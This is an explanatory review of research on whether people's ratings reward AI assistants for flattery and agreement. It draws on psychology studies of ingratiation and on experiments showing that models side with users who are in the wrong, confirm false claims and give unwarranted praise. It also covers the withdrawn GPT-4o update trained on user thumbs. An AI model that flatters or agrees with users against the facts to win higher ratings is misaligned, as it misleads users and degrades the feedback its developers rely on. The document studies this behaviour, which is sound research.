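# Flattery and agreement as drivers of users' ratings of AI answers

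## What users rate, and what counts as flattery and agreement

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to write from large amounts of text. Their developers also collect people's ratings of answers and train later versions to earn higher ratings. People give higher ratings to answers that are correct and useful. They may also give higher ratings to answers that agree with them or praise their ideas, even when those answers are wrong. Since 2023, a growing number of experiments have tried to measure this effect and trace what happens to models trained on the resulting ratings.

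*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers to a question from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on who is at fault in everyday disputes. A park visitor asked whether their group was wrong to leave their bags on a tree branch after looking for a rubbish bin and finding none. OpenAI's model GPT-4o said the visitor was not at fault, calling the intention to clean up commendable and the lack of bins unfortunate. A human commenter said the visitor was at fault because people are expected to take their trash home from a park without bins, and added that bins attract vermin.

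Most people would guess that the visitor would score the first answer higher than the second. The first answer gives a kinder verdict, adds a compliment and is more polite, so we couldn't tell from a high score which of these had raised it.

### Agreement, validation, flattery and manner

Agreement means endorsing a claim, opinion or judgement that the user has stated or implied, whether or not it is right. For example, an assistant that confirms a user's sum is agreeing with the user even if the sum is wrong.

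Validation means telling users that their feelings, actions or self-image are justified. It often accompanies agreement but can occur without it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts what the user said but still validates the user.

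Flattery is praising users or their work more than they deserve. Unlike sympathy, praise always evaluates something. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) contrast "I understand why you feel that way", which accepts a feeling without evaluating the user, with "That is a brilliant insight", which evaluates the user's thinking. A model can flatter a user even while rejecting their argument.

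A warm manner is a separate matter again. Psychologists use the term conversational receptiveness for language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with an opposing view, and a speaker can be receptive while disagreeing strongly. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, illustrate this with a user who likes a poem and asks whether the model likes it too. Without the hint, the model would have judged the poem to be bad. Four answers are possible:

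| | Verdict stays negative | Verdict moves to match the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive | I see why you like it, but it has important flaws | I see why you like it, and I also find it excellent |
| Dismissive | It is bad, and you are wrong to like it | I like it |

The curt "I like it" defers to the user completely. The answer that names the flaws doesn't defer at all, yet many readers would find it friendlier.

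### When agreement becomes sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreement, validation or praise that the facts or merits do not warrant. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) trace the word to the Greek for "fig" and "to show", and to Athenian rules on fig exports, under which some people made false accusations for private gain. The dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) still describe a sycophant as someone who praises the powerful to get something from them. Research on language models has mostly dropped this motive, since nobody can observe one in a model's output. Much of the later work builds on the experiments in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which applied the term to a model that seeks human approval in unwanted ways.

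The definition of sycophancy has to include "unwanted" or "unwarranted" because much agreement is correct, and a measure that counted all agreement would penalise a model for confirming true statements. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore label the user's claim before they look at the answer. Their seven labels range from valid, through contested, to claims about personal experience that no outsider can verify. The researchers count agreement against the model only where the claim called for correction or qualification.

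For factual questions, sycophantic agreement can be defined exactly. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) calls agreement sycophantic when the model's answer matches a user's false claim, and genuine when the claim is true. To avoid counting ignorance as sycophancy, the study also requires that the model give the true answer when asked neutrally. This condition matters less for explaining ratings than for explaining models, because the user reads the same answer whether or not the model could have given the true one.

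Praise has no true answer to check against. Vennemeyer and colleagues estimate how much praise a contribution warrants from its quality and from what one would expect of that person, and count only the surplus:

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

Enthusiasm over a simple sum suits a five-year-old but is excessive for an engineer. People only partly agree on which answers are excessive. When two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, labelled answers as excessive or not, their agreement was 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with the labels of Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged 0.45.

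Sycophancy is even harder to identify in personal advice, where researchers call it social sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues define it as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in an encounter. An answer can preserve face by affirming the user or by avoiding any imposition, as when it hedges or leaves a doubtful premise unchallenged. Because there is no fact to check, researchers compare the answer with what other people would say, such as the forum's verdict on the park visitor. This standard is usable, but it depends on the norms of the people who vote.

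Social sycophancy scores also reflect an answer's manner. Among answers that told a forum poster they were in the wrong, Isley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between receptiveness and social sycophancy scores. They then had a language model rewrite human comments to be more receptive. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply. So when a study finds that users like socially sycophantic answers, courtesy may be part of the reason.

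The 106 experts surveyed in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) recognised flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but they too disagreed about soft tone and cushioned criticism. The choice of definition can reverse a result. Ye and colleagues point to one benchmark, based on factual rebuttals, that ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model tested, and another, based on social sycophancy, that ranked it the least.

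### Who gives the ratings

In the studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed, researchers measured whether a model changed its answer to suit the user, but none explicitly measured how people perceived the result. Those studies can show that models are sycophantic. Finding out whether users reward sycophancy requires looking at their ratings, which come in several forms.

Scale scores come mostly from paid participants in experiments. In their *Science* experiments, Cheng and colleagues used seven-point scales to measure response quality and two kinds of trust: belief in the system's capability and belief in its integrity. They also asked participants how likely they were to return with similar questions. Saying they would return is weaker evidence than actually returning, which a company can observe. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, collected ratings of respectfulness,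 trustworthiness and satisfaction after people had discussed policy questions with an assistant or used it to improve an email. Scores like these are used in training only if a developer decides to fit a model to them.

Pairwise preferences, in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, are the traditional raw material of training. Who does the picking varies a good deal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare three well-known collections:

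- HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves.
- Chatbot Arena gathers votes from people who put their own questions to two models on an open website.
- Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to capture a diversity of values.

Only Arena voters have a real stake in the conversations they rate. When Sharma and colleagues tested whether people prefer a convincing falsehood to a correction, their crowdworkers judged answers to someone else's misconception. Such workers can fall for a good argument, but they have less reason to enjoy being told "you're right".

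Live user signals are reactions that ordinary users leave in a deployed product, such as a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart. The person clicking is usually the person the answer agreed or disagreed with. These signals can be used directly in training, as they were in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. They can also influence which model is released. OpenAI describes testing candidate models on a small share of users and comparing thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model that pleases users can be chosen for release even if it wasn't trained on any clicks.

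Developers usually use ratings to shape an assistant's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A developer first collects many pairwise preferences, then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict from a prompt and an answer how highly people would rate that answer. The assistant then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because no team of people could score so many answers, but it has no separate way to tell whether an answer is true. If raters tended to choose answers that agreed with the user, agreement will help predict their choices, and the reward model will give such answers higher scores.

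### Two measures of size

Studies use different scales, so a raw difference of half a point means little by itself. The standardised difference, *d*, is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If agreeing answers average 5.0 and correcting answers 4.5 on a seven-point scale, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, then *d* = 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4.

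For pairwise data, the natural measure is the chance that the more agreeable answer wins, where 50% means that agreeableness makes no difference. This chance and *d* can be roughly converted into each other. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a random score from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A *d* of 0.2 gives 56%, 0.5 gives 64% and 0.8 gives 71%. The conversion is only a guide, because people who see two answers side by side notice contrasts that people rating a single answer can't see.

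How often the more agreeable answer wins depends on whether ties are counted. In HH-RLHF, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 24.9% and equally agreeable in the rest. They report a win–loss margin of 10.6 percentage points. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time.

### Holding accuracy fixed

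That 59% includes both users who were right and users who were wrong, and when the user is right, the agreeable answer tends to be the accurate one. The narrower question here is how much agreement adds to a rating when accuracy is held fixed.

Simple arithmetic can separate the effect of agreement on ratings from that of accuracy. Suppose accuracy adds *b* points to a rating and agreement adds *a*. When the user is right, an answer that confirms the claim is also accurate, so it leads one that disputes it by *a* + *b*. When the user is wrong, the agreeing answer gains *a* but loses *b*, so it leads the correcting answer by *a* − *b*. This second lead is the reward gap, the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers when the user is mistaken. Half the sum of the two leads is *a*. If the leads were 1.5 and −0.5 points, agreement would be worth half a point and accuracy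 a full point. Raters can therefore value agreement and still rate corrections higher, as long as they value accuracy more.

The sum assumes that raters can tell which answer is accurate. Users who hold a mistaken belief often cannot, and they may give the agreeing answer a high score because they think it is correct, not because they like being agreed with. The effect on training is the same in both cases, but using better-informed raters would fix only the honest errors and might do nothing about a preference for agreement.

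Some studies avoid the problem by using topics that have no right answer, as Naveed and Fain did when they had people discuss a four-day working week. Others hold manner fixed. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave its agreeing and neutral assistants the same instructions on tone and varied only how they responded to the participant's views. Sharma and colleagues used statistics instead. They had a model label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, including truthfulness and a match with the user's beliefs, and estimated what each feature added with the others held constant.

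A default model, one with no added instruction to be more or less agreeable, is not a neutral baseline. On one set of opinion questions, Naveed and Fain's default model agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for a version told to put accuracy first and 89.5% for a version told to agree. An experiment that compares a more agreeable model with the default may find little difference in ratings, because the default already provides most of the agreement users enjoy.

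There are two main competing views of what users reward in AI answers. One, based chiefly on the *Science* experiments, is that users reward agreement and validation whether or not they are deserved. The other, which draws part of its evidence from Isley and colleagues, is that users reward respect, accept corrections given respectfully, and give lower ratings to flattery they recognize as insincere.

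## What flattery does between people, and when early computers did it

Psychologists studied flattery and agreement for decades before AI assistants existed. They use the term ingratiation for praising people, agreeing with them or presenting yourself well in order to be liked. Both views of what AI users reward can draw on this research. Flattery usually works on the person who receives it, often even when that person doubts its sincerity. It works less well when the motive shows, and onlookers tend to dislike it.

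### Jones's account of ingratiation

The American social psychologist Edward E. Jones set out a theory of ingratiation in his 1964 book *Ingratiation* and described three main tactics. Praise, which he called other-enhancement, works because people like those who think highly of them. Opinion conformity means voicing agreement with the other person's views, and it works because people like those who resemble them. In self-presentation, ingratiators can display their own strengths or play them down so that the other person's look greater.

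Jones counted an act as ingratiation only if the person did it to win someone's liking. In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, Roos Vonk gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam, which is ordinary kindness unless you hope to borrow the friend's car afterwards. Ingratiators typically want something specific, such as a loan, a raise or a good grade, but Vonk adds that people often do it without noticing.

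In an experiment by Zanna and Pack (1975), the prospect of a reward prompted the behaviour. Women learned that they would meet a man who was either attractive or unattractive, and who held either traditional or liberal attitudes toward women. They presented themselves as more liberal to a liberal man and more traditional to a traditional one, but only if the man was attractive.

Jones also saw that the people with the most to gain from flattery are the least believable flatterers, a problem known as the ingratiator's dilemma. An employee whose promotion depends on one manager has a strong reason to praise that manager, but the manager knows this. The more the employee depends on the manager, the more tempting flattery becomes and the less credible it is. The same compliment would be easier to believe from a stranger with nothing to gain.

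*Psyched-up to Suck-up* (2016), a study of company directors and their recommendations for board seats, describes a problem with ingratiation, which is that high-status people are the most worth winning over but tend to be the hardest to win over this way. It proposes that directors manage their own thoughts before they meet a high-status colleague.

Skilled ingratiators try to hide their motive. According to JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, they agree with the other person on important issues and disagree on minor ones. They also avoid vague or excessive praise, and praise qualities for which the person wants approval but lacks full confidence. If this is right, the most effective flattery is also the hardest to detect, and an experiment that uses only gushing praise may underestimate the effect of subtler flattery.

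### Gordon's meta-analysis

Gordon (1996) combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of a person's performance and a significantly stronger positive effect on liking. One plausible reason is that people can usually check their judgment of someone's performance against the work itself, but have nothing similar to check their liking against.

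The effect also varied by tactic. *Political Skills which Increase Income*, an online guide to research on careers, reports that Gordon analysed 69 studies and lists his results as standardised differences (*d*) between people who used a tactic and people who did not:

| Tactic | *d* |
|---|---|
| Praising the other person | 0.31 |
| Agreeing with the other person's opinions | 0.23 |
| Self-presentation | 0.15 |
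| Several tactics together, or tactics the ingratiator chose | 0.10 |
| Doing favours | 0.05 |

These effects are small. At the largest, which is for praise, a person who flatters would score higher than one who doesn't about 59% of the time.

The average for self-presentation combines tactics with very different effects. Modesty had a *d* of 0.77, and apologising for a poor performance 0.59. Self-promotion had a *d* of −0.17, so people who boasted did slightly worse than people who made no attempt to impress. Each figure is based on only some of the 69 studies and is less certain than the overall pattern. The tactics with the largest effects involve lowering oneself, which is relevant here because AI assistants also apologise often when users challenge them.

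Nonverbal behaviour and calling people by name also backfired slightly, with a *d* of −0.14. An experiment based on Jones's theory suggests why. Men and women spent 15 minutes in pairs getting to know each other. The researchers told some of the men to use their partner's name, and they did so about six times on average. The women rated these men as more eager to make a good impression, but also more phony and distant, and were less keen to talk to them again.

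Gordon compared studies in which the ingratiation was more or less obvious to the person judging it, and found that it had less effect when it was more obvious. *Political Skills which Increase Income* reports, however, that people still generally responded well to flattery when they knew that the flatterer wanted something.

Laboratory studies found much larger effects than studies in real workplaces, where the average effect was negative. Transparency may also explain this difference, because the setting no longer predicted the size of the effect once Gordon's analysis took transparency into account. Colleagues who see each other every day can tell when someone's behaviour changes, and this may weaken flattery at work more than the length of the relationship does.

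Later evidence from workplaces is more favourable to flatterers. Higgins, Judge and Ferris (2003) pooled 23 studies of influence tactics and success at work, and found a correlation of 0.23 for ingratiation, close to the 0.26 for rational argument. The correlation for ingratiation was again weaker in the field (0.21) than in the laboratory (0.33), but it was still positive. A field correlation is weak evidence of cause, because likeable employees may both give more compliments and get better reviews for other reasons. The laboratory results are firmer evidence that ingratiation raises ratings, though they may overstate the size of the effect.

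Gordon's results also complicate the ingratiator's dilemma. Praise was the most effective tactic whether people aimed it at superiors, peers or subordinates. It beat the other tactics by the widest margin with superiors, even though they should find the motive easiest to see and the praise most suspect. Among peers, agreement did almost as well.

### Why flattery works on its target

Much of the answer is that the boss is the person receiving the praise. Researchers can isolate the effect of being the target by having one group receive praise while another watches someone else receive the same praise. *Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders* (Jones, Stires and colleagues, 1968) examined this distinction early in the field's history, and Gordon's meta-analysis confirmed that the effect of ingratiation depends on whether the person judging it is the target or a bystander.

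In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), Vonk found that targets of flattery judge the flatterer more kindly than observers do. Vonk attributes this to self-enhancement, the desire to think well of oneself. People who believe they are good writers see nothing odd in a compliment on their writing, because it matches what they already think. An observer has no such reason to accept it and is more likely to wonder what the flatterer wants.

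The flatterer may be no more critical of the exchange than the target is. Jones described the result as an "autistic conspiracy", using the adjective in its old sense of thinking shaped by one's own wishes. The flatterer gets the favour, the target gets the praise, and both come away feeling that they got along well, so neither has much reason to examine what happened.

In their review of the research, Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, point to reciprocity as another explanation besides self-enhancement. People find it hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of them, and a compliment can leave them feeling that they owe something in return. If people respond to flattery mainly out of obligation, it should lose much of its power when it comes from a program, which nobody can repay, but it should lose less if they respond because praise makes them feel good about themselves.

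### Praise that people see through

An advertisement is a useful test of flattery because readers owe it no favours and know its purpose. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, marketing researchers in Hong Kong, used one in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants judged a new department store from an advert that praised readers for their impeccable sense of style, and they overwhelmingly recognised the praise as flattery meant to sell clothes.

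Chan and Sengupta distinguished between two attitudes that a person can hold at the same time. An explicit attitude is a considered judgement, in which people correct for flattery. An implicit attitude is a more automatic reaction. The participants' implicit attitudes toward the store were more favourable than their explicit ones, and better predicted how likely they said they were to shop there or join its club. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reports that the students who took part rated the store higher after the flattering message when they had little time to think, and also when the researchers asked them a few days later.

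A further experiment tested whether self-enhancement was behind this. Some participants first wrote about a part of their personality they wanted to change, while others wrote about a trait they valued. Flattery had a stronger effect on the implicit attitudes of those who had criticised themselves than on those of participants who had affirmed themselves. This is consistent with the idea that people welcome flattery because it makes them feel better about themselves, since people who already feel good have less need of it.

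In the abstract in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, Chan and Sengupta concluded that a person's implicit attitude has more influence than the explicit one, even after the person has consciously corrected for the flattery. Their evidence on shopping is largely about stated intentions rather than purchases. But it raises a problem for anyone who collects ratings, because people may mark down obvious flattery when they stop to think, yet reward it in a quick reaction or when they later decide whether to come back.

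### How observers judge flatterers and the people they flatter

Observers are more suspicious, but they don't always just disapprove. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied people who saw someone else receive a flattering compliment that seemed sincere. Earlier work suggested that observers would not hold such a compliment against the person who gave it. Chan and Sengupta proposed that observers might have positive considered attitudes but would also spontaneously compare themselves with the person praised.

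That comparison tends to produce envy. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2016), observers felt benign envy, which motivates people to improve themselves, when the praise seemed sincere. When it seemed insincere, they felt malicious envy, which makes people want to harm the person they envy. Both kinds frustrated observers, which made them dislike both the flatterer and the person flattered. This appeared only in their implicit reactions, so an ordinary questionnaire would have missed it.

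People can evidently dislike a flatterer and still do business with one. HKUST reports that in the last study, people who had watched a salesperson flatter someone else were more willing to buy an expensive, stylish item, apparently to reduce their envy.

Observers can also think less of people who give in to flattery. Rogers and colleagues examined reactions to leaders who granted favours to people who had flattered them, in seven main studies and six supplementary ones with 4,612 participants in all. Observers often concluded that such a leader had naively fallen for the flattery. They rated the leader as less competent, felt less committed to him or her and saw the organisation as less fair.

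Warmth was the exception, since granting a favour looks generous and could make leaders seem warmer to observers who did not know them well. Established leaders gained no such benefit, probably because observers who know a leader think more about the colleagues who lose out.

Rogers and colleagues also tested what happens when the leader seems to know what the flatterer is doing. PsyPost's *Flattery can harm leaders' reputations and their organization* reports that this apparent awareness reduced the harm to the leader's reputation, but that granting the favour still made the leader look less competent. Many of these studies used hypothetical scenarios, which gave observers little to consider besides the flattery. In a real office, observers would also know the leader's record, so the penalty might be smaller.

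### Flattery from a computer

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether people are susceptible to flattery from computers, and whether its effects are the same as those of flattery from other people. The 41 participants played a guessing game in which they helped a computer learn to tell animals apart. After they made a suggestion, the computer responded with text on the screen.

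The experiment had three conditions:

- In the sincere praise condition, the computer praised the suggestions, and participants believed that the praise reflected a real evaluation of them.
- In the flattery condition, the computer gave similar praise, but participants knew from the instructions that it had nothing to do with the quality of their suggestions.
- In the generic condition, the computer moved the game along without any evaluation.

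Participants who received praise they knew to be meaningless were in a better mood than those who received no evaluation. They also thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. Participants who believed the praise was sincere responded similarly.

This result favours self-enhancement over reciprocity as an explanation, because the participants had little reason to feel they owed the computer anything and it had no favour to ask. Seeing through flattery usually means noticing a selfish motive, as when an employee praises a boss, but here it meant noticing that the praise contained no information. People may resent selfish flattery more than uninformative praise, so the experiment doesn't show that users would be equally forgiving of a machine they suspected of trying to manipulate them.

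The sample was also small, with about 14 people in each condition. At that size, the difference between two groups has to reach a *d* of almost 0.8 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could detect only large effects. Small samples that find an effect also tend to exaggerate it. The similarity between sincere praise and flattery is even weaker evidence, because the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between those groups. The experiment didn't include a human flatterer either, so the second claim rests on a comparison with earlier research on people.

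### What this research predicts for ratings of AI answers

If flattery and agreement affect people the same way whether they come from an AI assistant or a person, they should raise ratings of how much users like an assistant more than ratings of how competent they think it is. An experiment that asks about enjoyment should then find a larger effect than one that asks about accuracy, and an overall score or a thumbs-up would mix the two. But the difference could be smaller for AI than in Gordon's studies, because an assistant's agreement is part of the answer the user rates, whereas an employee's compliments are separate from the work the boss evaluates. A user who is mistaken may therefore take the assistant's agreement for competence.

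The effect should also weaken when the motive is obvious. An AI assistant could be less affected by the ingratiator's dilemma, because it has no promotion to win and many users may never ask why it is praising them. Users who consider that the company behind it wants to keep them as customers may be more suspicious. Familiarity could also weaken the effect, because a user who gets the same compliment for every question will eventually learn that it means little. But the experiments on adverts and early computers suggest that users who discount the praise may still enjoy it, so they might reward flattery with a quick click even if they would criticise it in a careful review.

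Finally, the person an assistant flatters should rate the answer more highly than a bystander who reads the same exchange. Someone who asks for feedback on their own poem has a stake in hearing that it is good, while a paid rater has none and is freer to find the praise excessive. Crowdworkers' ratings of answers to other people's questions may therefore understate the effect on ordinary users. This prediction is better supported for praise than for agreement, because the experiments on flattery described here varied compliments, and a bystander who shares the user's opinion may enjoy hearing it confirmed just as much.

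## The view that users reward agreement whether or not it is deserved

The case for this view starts with personal advice. A person who asks an assistant whether they treated a friend badly usually hopes to hear that they didn't, and has no way to look up the answer. Cheng and colleagues argue that people like to think of themselves as generous, honourable and moral, and that an answer approving of what they did lets them keep thinking so without changing anything. The good feeling then carries over to their opinion of the adviser. Earlier research had found that people judge an algorithm as fairer and more trustworthy when its decision favours them, and Cheng and colleagues expected people to judge a chatbot the same way when it takes their side.

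On this account, users who reward flattery believe they are rewarding good advice, so asking them to rate an answer's quality or trustworthiness, instead of how much they enjoyed it, would not remove the effect.

Users have many chances to reward undeserved agreement, because assistants often give it. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum about everyday disputes, where the forum had judged each poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Most of the team works at Stanford University, which quotes them as saying that AI advice does not give people "tough love" by default (Stanford University, 2026).

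### Three experiments on interpersonal conflict

The main evidence on ratings comes from three experiments that Cheng and colleagues ran with 2,405 people in the United States. In studies 2a (804 people) and 2b (801), each participant read one of four disputes from the forum and imagined having posted it. The disputes concerned relatives, shared housework, parenting and social expectations. The researchers had picked posts whose authors the forum blamed but GPT-4o defended, and they did not tell participants the forum's verdict.

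The sycophantic reply was GPT-4o's own defence of the author. For the other reply, the researchers had GPT-4o make the forum's case against the author in the same style. Each participant read only one reply, wrote an impression of it and a message to the other person in the dispute, and then answered the rating questions.

Study 3 used real disputes instead of an imagined one. Its 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as one about leaving someone out or interfering in someone else's business, and discussed it with GPT-4o in an eight-turn live chat. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of the model, one instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

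In all three studies, people rated the sycophantic answers higher on every measure. The table gives the estimated advantage in points, on scales that all end at 7, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Study 2a: imagined dispute | Study 2b: imagined dispute | Study 3: own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response quality | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
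| Performance trust | 0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | 0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Moral trust | 0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | 0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Likelihood of returning | 0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | 0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Performance trust combines ratings of how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the assistant seemed. Moral trust covers qualities such as truthfulness, integrity and goodwill. When people heard that they were in the right, their wish to return to the assistant rose most, but performance trust rose nearly as much as moral trust. Studies of ingratiation between people had suggested that agreement would raise liking much more than perceived competence. The rise in performance trust would be expected if people took the assistant's agreement as a sign of competence.

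Quality ratings were 9% higher in study 2a and the live chat, and about 15% higher in study 2b. Performance trust was 6 to 8% higher, moral trust 6 to 9% higher, and the likelihood of returning 13% higher. The similar results for imagined and real conflicts are a little surprising, because flattery generally works better on its target than on a bystander. But the conflicts and the wording of the criticism also differed between the studies, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of having a personal stake.

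The October 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues reported only studies 2a and 3, with 1,604 participants. Its estimates for the four ratings in those studies match the published ones. The published version added study 2b and corrected for testing several outcomes at once, which made some results look less certain. For example, the preprint gave p-values below 0.001 for every effect on trust, but in the published version the effect on performance trust in study 2a is significant only at the 5% level.

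The answers people preferred were also worse advice, at least by the forum's standard. In the two imagined-dispute studies, people who read the sycophantic reply rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right than those who read the critical one, and were 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The live chat had smaller effects in the same directions. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

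### Warm wording and human authorship

Study 2a also varied the tone of the replies, to check whether people were rewarding friendliness rather than a favourable verdict. GPT-4o rewrote both replies to sound like a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you", while keeping the content the same. The warmer wording had no significant effect on ratings of quality, performance trust or the wish to return, and it didn't change how far the reply swayed people's view of the dispute.

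Moral trust was the one exception. Cheng and colleagues report an interaction of −0.57, so the advantage of the sycophantic reply was 0.57 points smaller in one tone than in the other. The 0.61 in the table can't be an average over both tones, because the average gain in moral trust was 6%, which is less than half a point on a scale that ends at 7. It is presumably the advantage when both replies had a neutral tone. With a warm tone, the advantage would then be only 0.61 − 0.57 = 0.04 points. If so, a critical reply that sounded friendly received about as much moral trust as a flattering one.

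The evidence for this is weak, since the confidence interval for the interaction reaches zero and the two versions of the paper differ on the details. The preprint gives the same −0.57 for the wish to return and −0.63 for moral trust, and reports that warm wording alone raised moral trust by 0.41 points. In the published version, only the interaction for moral trust remains significant. Still, the evidence fits the rival view, which has more direct evidence that people accept respectful disagreement.

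In Study 2b, all participants read replies written by an AI, but the researchers told some of them that the reply came from another person. That label raised quality ratings by 0.64 points, performance trust by 0.56, moral trust by 1.09 and the likelihood of returning by 0.67. These effects were roughly as large as those of a favourable verdict, and larger for moral trust.

People rated an answer lower when they thought a machine had written it, but they still rated approval from the machine above criticism. Labeling a reply as machine-written did not significantly affect how much it changed their minds. Knowing that an assistant is a program seems to lower the rating of everything it writes without removing the advantage of agreement.

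### A choice between three assistants

In these experiments each person met only one assistant, so nobody could compare. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, a team that includes two of the authors of the *Science* paper, let people try several in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice, and to discuss it briefly with three assistants:

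- a sycophantic one that agreed with the user's views and supported them
- a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking a side
- a challenging one that questioned the user's views and gave counterarguments

The assistants appeared in random order as Models A, B and C. Participants had three turns with each, then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of participants, compared with the third expected by chance. The reported test statistic implies that the other 227 people split 125 to 102 between the neutral and challenging assistants. The result did not depend on the topic or the order in which people tried the assistants.

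When explaining their choice, people who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

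This doesn't fit well with the idea that users simply mistake agreement for good advice. Many of these people seem to have chosen the assistant they found most pleasant, without claiming that its advice was any better. If people can tell pleasant company from useful advice, a developer could reduce the reward for agreement by asking them which answer was more useful. But the ratings of quality in *Science* suggest that they can't, in which case a better question won't help much.

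The two results may differ because people in the choice experiment had just seen a neutral and a critical answer to their own problem, which could have made the sycophantic assistant's bias easier to notice. Ordinary users see one answer and rate it, much as the participants in the *Science* studies did.

### How close default assistants are to the sycophantic ones

Experiments with a sycophantic assistant reveal little about real products if no product behaves like it. Cheng and colleagues compared their sycophantic live-chat assistant with leading commercial models given no special instructions, and found that it endorsed users' actions about as often. Hall and Hart tested the same point on users in an experiment that *Computers in Human Behavior* published online in October 2026.

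Hall and Hart had 438 people each choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model in its default form. According to Lee's (2026) article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* on the Korean site Prism Agenda, people who talked to the validating chatbot were more drawn to it, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth.

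The default model had about the same effect as the validating one on attraction, enjoyment and depth of thought, though Lee gives no effect sizes. If the three groups were equal in size, each had 146 people, and an experiment with groups that size can reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more. So default assistants could be somewhat less enjoyable than fully validating ones without the experiment showing it.

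Hall and Hart ask in their title whether AI encourages lax thinking or whether "the human preference for validation" makes it do so, and Lee reports that they lean towards the second answer. In their experiment, people preferred a conversation from which they felt they learned less. But the experiment can't show that such preferences shaped the default model, because that depends on how developers use ratings in training.

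Lee points out that Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned, not whether they later made better decisions. The challenging chatbot may also have drawn longer replies only because people were defending themselves. Someone having a hard day may reasonably want comfort more than a lesson, and in that case rating the validating chatbot higher is not a mistake.

### Which assistant people think is biased

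Politics is a better test of whether people notice one-sidedness, because most people know that political questions have more than one side. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with their views to ones that challenged them, and consistently chose to interact with the agreeable ones.

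People also noticed slant only when it went against their own views. They thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, even though the sycophantic chatbots gave a one-sided selection of facts. This selection made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

Developers might try to discourage sycophancy by asking raters to mark down biased answers. These results suggest that this could backfire, with raters penalising the chatbot that disagreed with them rather than the one that flattered them.

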